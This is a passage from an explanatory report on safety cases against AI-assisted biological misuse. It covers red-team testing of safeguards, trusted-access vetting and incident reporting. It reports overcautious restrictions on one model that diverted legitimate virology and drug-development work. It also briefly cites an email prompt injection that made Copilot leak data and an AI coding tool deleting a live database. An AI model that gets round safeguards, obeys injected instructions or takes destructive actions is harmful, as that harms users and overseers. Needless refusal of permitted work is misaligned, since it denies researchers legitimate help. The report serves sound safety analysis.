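| 12 weeks | 3 | 0.05% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 40 weeks | 2 | 0.5% | 10% | 2% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.012** | **0.265** | **0.043** |

The uplift is the difference from the column without AI. Unprotected AI adds about 0.25 successful attacks a year and protected AI adds about 0.03. Multiplying each figure by the damage per attack gives the added risk, which the developer compares with its threshold.

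Nearly all of the remaining risk in this example comes from the two attackers willing to work for 40 weeks, because the safeguards have made the less patient attackers almost harmless. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of patient attackers. Experts have to guess this number at first, but the record could improve their guess. If investigators find attempts, the developer can use the gamma formula to update its estimate of how many there are, and the length of each attempt gives some evidence of the attacker's patience.

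#### Testing the safeguards

To estimate E(r), the developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past its safeguards. Experts in the threat write a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer measures how long each red team member takes to get useful answers. It scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.

Clymer and colleagues would test account bans separately, because repeatedly banning the red team's accounts would leave its members less time to look for weaknesses and make the results erratic. Instead, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. Another team estimates the right penalty by testing how hard it is to return after a ban, and experts adjust it for illegal methods the team can't use.

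The testers should be at least as capable as the amateurs they stand in for, and should earn large rewards for success. They shouldn't own shares in the company, since that could give them a reason to fail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* noted that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needed more research. Clymer and colleagues offer one way to relate the two.

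#### Updating the argument after release

Once the model is public, many more people can look for weaknesses, and one of them may share a method that works on almost any request. The red team keeps testing after release and watches for methods outsiders have found. The developer recalculates the risk as the results come in. If it expects the risk to exceed the threshold, it has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

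To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took about three months to exceed the threshold, because amateurs needed time to turn the model's help into an attack. This left the developer two months to spare. But the delay depends on the threat, and a month would be too slow if an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days.

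The developer uses the threat model to decide what to measure, and each new weakness changes the estimated risk before anyone exploits it. This combines anticipation with observation more closely than a single test before release does. Evidence of real misuse could also change the estimate, though a month without observed misuse would be only weak evidence that the safeguards were working.

#### Where the argument could fail

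The safety case is a tree of claims, and the top claim is only as secure as those beneath it, many of which rest on expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. A developer can choose pessimistic inputs, but doing so everywhere may lead to false alarms and needless restrictions. The method also works poorly when attackers need only a few answers, or when there are too many routes to harm for one set of requests to represent.

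One claim in the tree is that the model can raise the risk substantially only by helping amateurs along one route. The specialists in Anthropic's published biology cases make this harder to assume for newer models, even if none of them intended harm. A developer with such cases in its record would need a separate argument about experts, because they have laboratory skills that amateurs lack.

OpenAI had already broadened its threat model without waiting for such a case. Its main threshold for biological risk concerned novices, but outside specialists pointed out that helping experts was also dangerous, and OpenAI added safeguards against this before releasing ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

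### Safeguards adopted before proof

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards against biological weapons before establishing that their models could give serious help. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it requires for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

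Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 met this description, but it could no longer rule it out. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks related to such weapons, and some outside testers said it performed unlike any model they had tested. Anthropic also wanted to start improving the protections before it was sure it needed them. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold.

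Anthropic didn't need a record of biological misuse to train the new classifiers. It wrote rules separating prohibited uses from acceptable ones, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. Developers can use this method against a threat that nobody has carried out, although any gaps in the rules will carry over to the classifiers. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some harmless requests by mistake and to increase computing costs moderately.

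In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI rejected waiting to see whether a biological attack happened before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It admitted that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions and could not definitively predict real misuse.

A month later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, as having "High" biological capability. This rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but Fortune (2025) quoted a researcher at the company who thought releasing it without such protections would still have been "deeply irresponsible".

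Tests of ChatGPT agent gave mixed evidence of biological risk. It answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. It did no better than earlier models at solving problems in virology experiments. Experts who tried it found that it could compress days of research into minutes, but that its mistakes could set a user with some experience back by months. OpenAI justified its decision by citing accumulated improvements that might each look minor alone. It later gave the same precautionary rating to gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5.

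Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, restricting a wide range of research questions "out of an abundance of caution". It later explained that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user carry out dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give this assurance about its newest models. Those test results don't show that the 2025 protections were unnecessary, because Anthropic had designed them mainly to stop people with only basic training.

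The restrictions hindered legitimate users, especially some of those who could benefit most from the model. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that some legitimate users would be frustrated. Even after Anthropic greatly reduced the number of diverted questions, Fable 5 still sent work on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Claude Opus 5. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, professional researchers and drug developers therefore could not yet use Fable 5 for their work.

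These decisions fit the gamma calculation, since a few years without a biological attack would barely have changed either company's estimate of the risk. But the calculation doesn't show that any particular restriction's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Trusted access

Anthropic proposes offering the most powerful biology tools only to users it has vetted. It argues that a classifier evaluates the request, while the danger often depends on who is making it and why. If a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher ask the same technical question, a classifier given only the question must allow both or block both.

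In the toxin cases, the classifier allowed most of the work by design. A stricter classifier could have stopped that work, but it would also have stopped people developing painkillers. Anthropic concluded that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to provide its models' most advanced biological abilities. It would combine them with filters for the most dangerous content, evidence about users' accounts and institutions, and enough stored data to identify misuse.

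With ASL-3, Anthropic introduced a system for exempting approved users from particular classifiers. It first checks that their organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed Anthropic's rules. Anthropic continues to monitor exempted users and can turn the classifiers back on. OpenAI announced a similar programme for ChatGPT agent, in which vetted users could get detailed answers about research with both good and harmful uses, but no help with weapons.

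Anthropic has applied the same idea to hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers a related model, Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to extend access to Mythos 5 through a broader programme.

Suppose a million honest scientists and ten weapons researchers want access. If vetting admits 90% of the honest scientists and 20% of the weapons researchers, 900,000 honest scientists and two weapons researchers get access. Blocking everyone would keep out those two as well, but it would also block all the honest research. Removing the classifier for everyone would let in all ten.

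The programme's weakness is in the 20%. A state weapons programme can employ real scientists at real institutions, as the Soviet Union did at Biopreparat. Vetting is better at excluding amateurs and people with false identities than at detecting a secret purpose within a respected laboratory. It also disadvantages honest independent researchers, who have no institution to vouch for them.

Vetting should make misuse easier to recognise and investigate, because the developer knows who the user is and can compare their requests with the work they said they would do. But the people turned away may use another model, where the developer can't see them. Finding little misuse among trusted users therefore doesn't show that there is little among everyone else.

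### Reporting near misses and hazards

A developer can learn more about rare harm by recording events that almost caused it. Wei and Heim (2026) distinguish four levels in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. A hazard is a condition in a system that could lead to harm, and a situation arises when the outside world is exposed to the hazard. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, and a harm event is one that did.

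For example, a flaw in a biology classifier is a hazard. Releasing the model with that flaw creates a situation. If a would-be attacker exploits the flaw to get instructions for a weapon but fails to make one, that is a near miss.

Near misses can change an estimate of catastrophe risk even when the absence of catastrophes barely affects it. Suppose threat modellers expect four near misses a year, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, and think that 0.5% of them will turn into catastrophes. Their initial estimate is again 0.020 catastrophes a year. If the developer detects half of all near misses and records 20 in four years, the gamma formula gives about 9.3 near misses a year, and so about 0.047 catastrophes a year, more than double the initial estimate, even though no catastrophe has occurred.

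The 0.5% remains a judgement, and it could differ greatly between kinds of near miss. An attacker who fails to buy one chemical may be much closer to success than one who can't understand the instructions. Reports should therefore record what prevented the harm.

They should also keep near misses and hazards separate from actual harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* lists both an AI programming tool's deletion of a company's live database and a demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data. Only the deletion had a documented victim. In total, 184 of the registry's 487 records involved harm, but only five of those 184 came from the 285 records of researchers' demonstrations or responsible disclosures. The registry's compilers warn that the overall share of records involving harm mostly reflects how people reported the cases, not how dangerous AI agents are.

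#### Who reports, and to whom

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both learning from incidents and holding companies accountable. People have a reason to keep quiet if a regulator fines them for what they report, so separate systems for each purpose may work better.

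Aviation has the best-known system for learning from incidents. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator. NASA can keep reporters anonymous and offer them some protection from liability. Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator. But it can't measure how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many people choose not to report.

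Pesticide reporting is a closer model for harms that many different people might notice. American authorities collect information from farm workers, doctors, poison centres, laboratories and others, since none of them sees the whole problem. For AI misuse, the equivalents could include victims, banks, messaging companies and outside researchers. Wei and Heim note that not every AI developer gives users and the public a way to report harm, and that developers with reporting forms don't always ask what happened.

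More reports would raise d for misuse that has visible effects, but would do less for secret preparation. Hazard reports can still help, because a researcher can find a weak classifier without finding an attacker. But publishing the details could help attackers, so the developer may need to receive these reports in confidence and fix the weakness before anyone publishes them.

#### Duties in California and the EU

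According to Wei and Heim, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state, and creates a hotline for the public. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets out a duty for providers to report "serious incidents" to national regulators.

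Duties to report incidents matter most when a company would otherwise keep an incident to itself. But duties that apply only to serious incidents will leave out many of the near misses that could have warned of them. The voluntary aviation system suggests a way to fill this gap. Regulators could enforce the duty to report serious harm, while a separate body with no power to punish collected reports of near misses and hazards from anyone willing to describe them.
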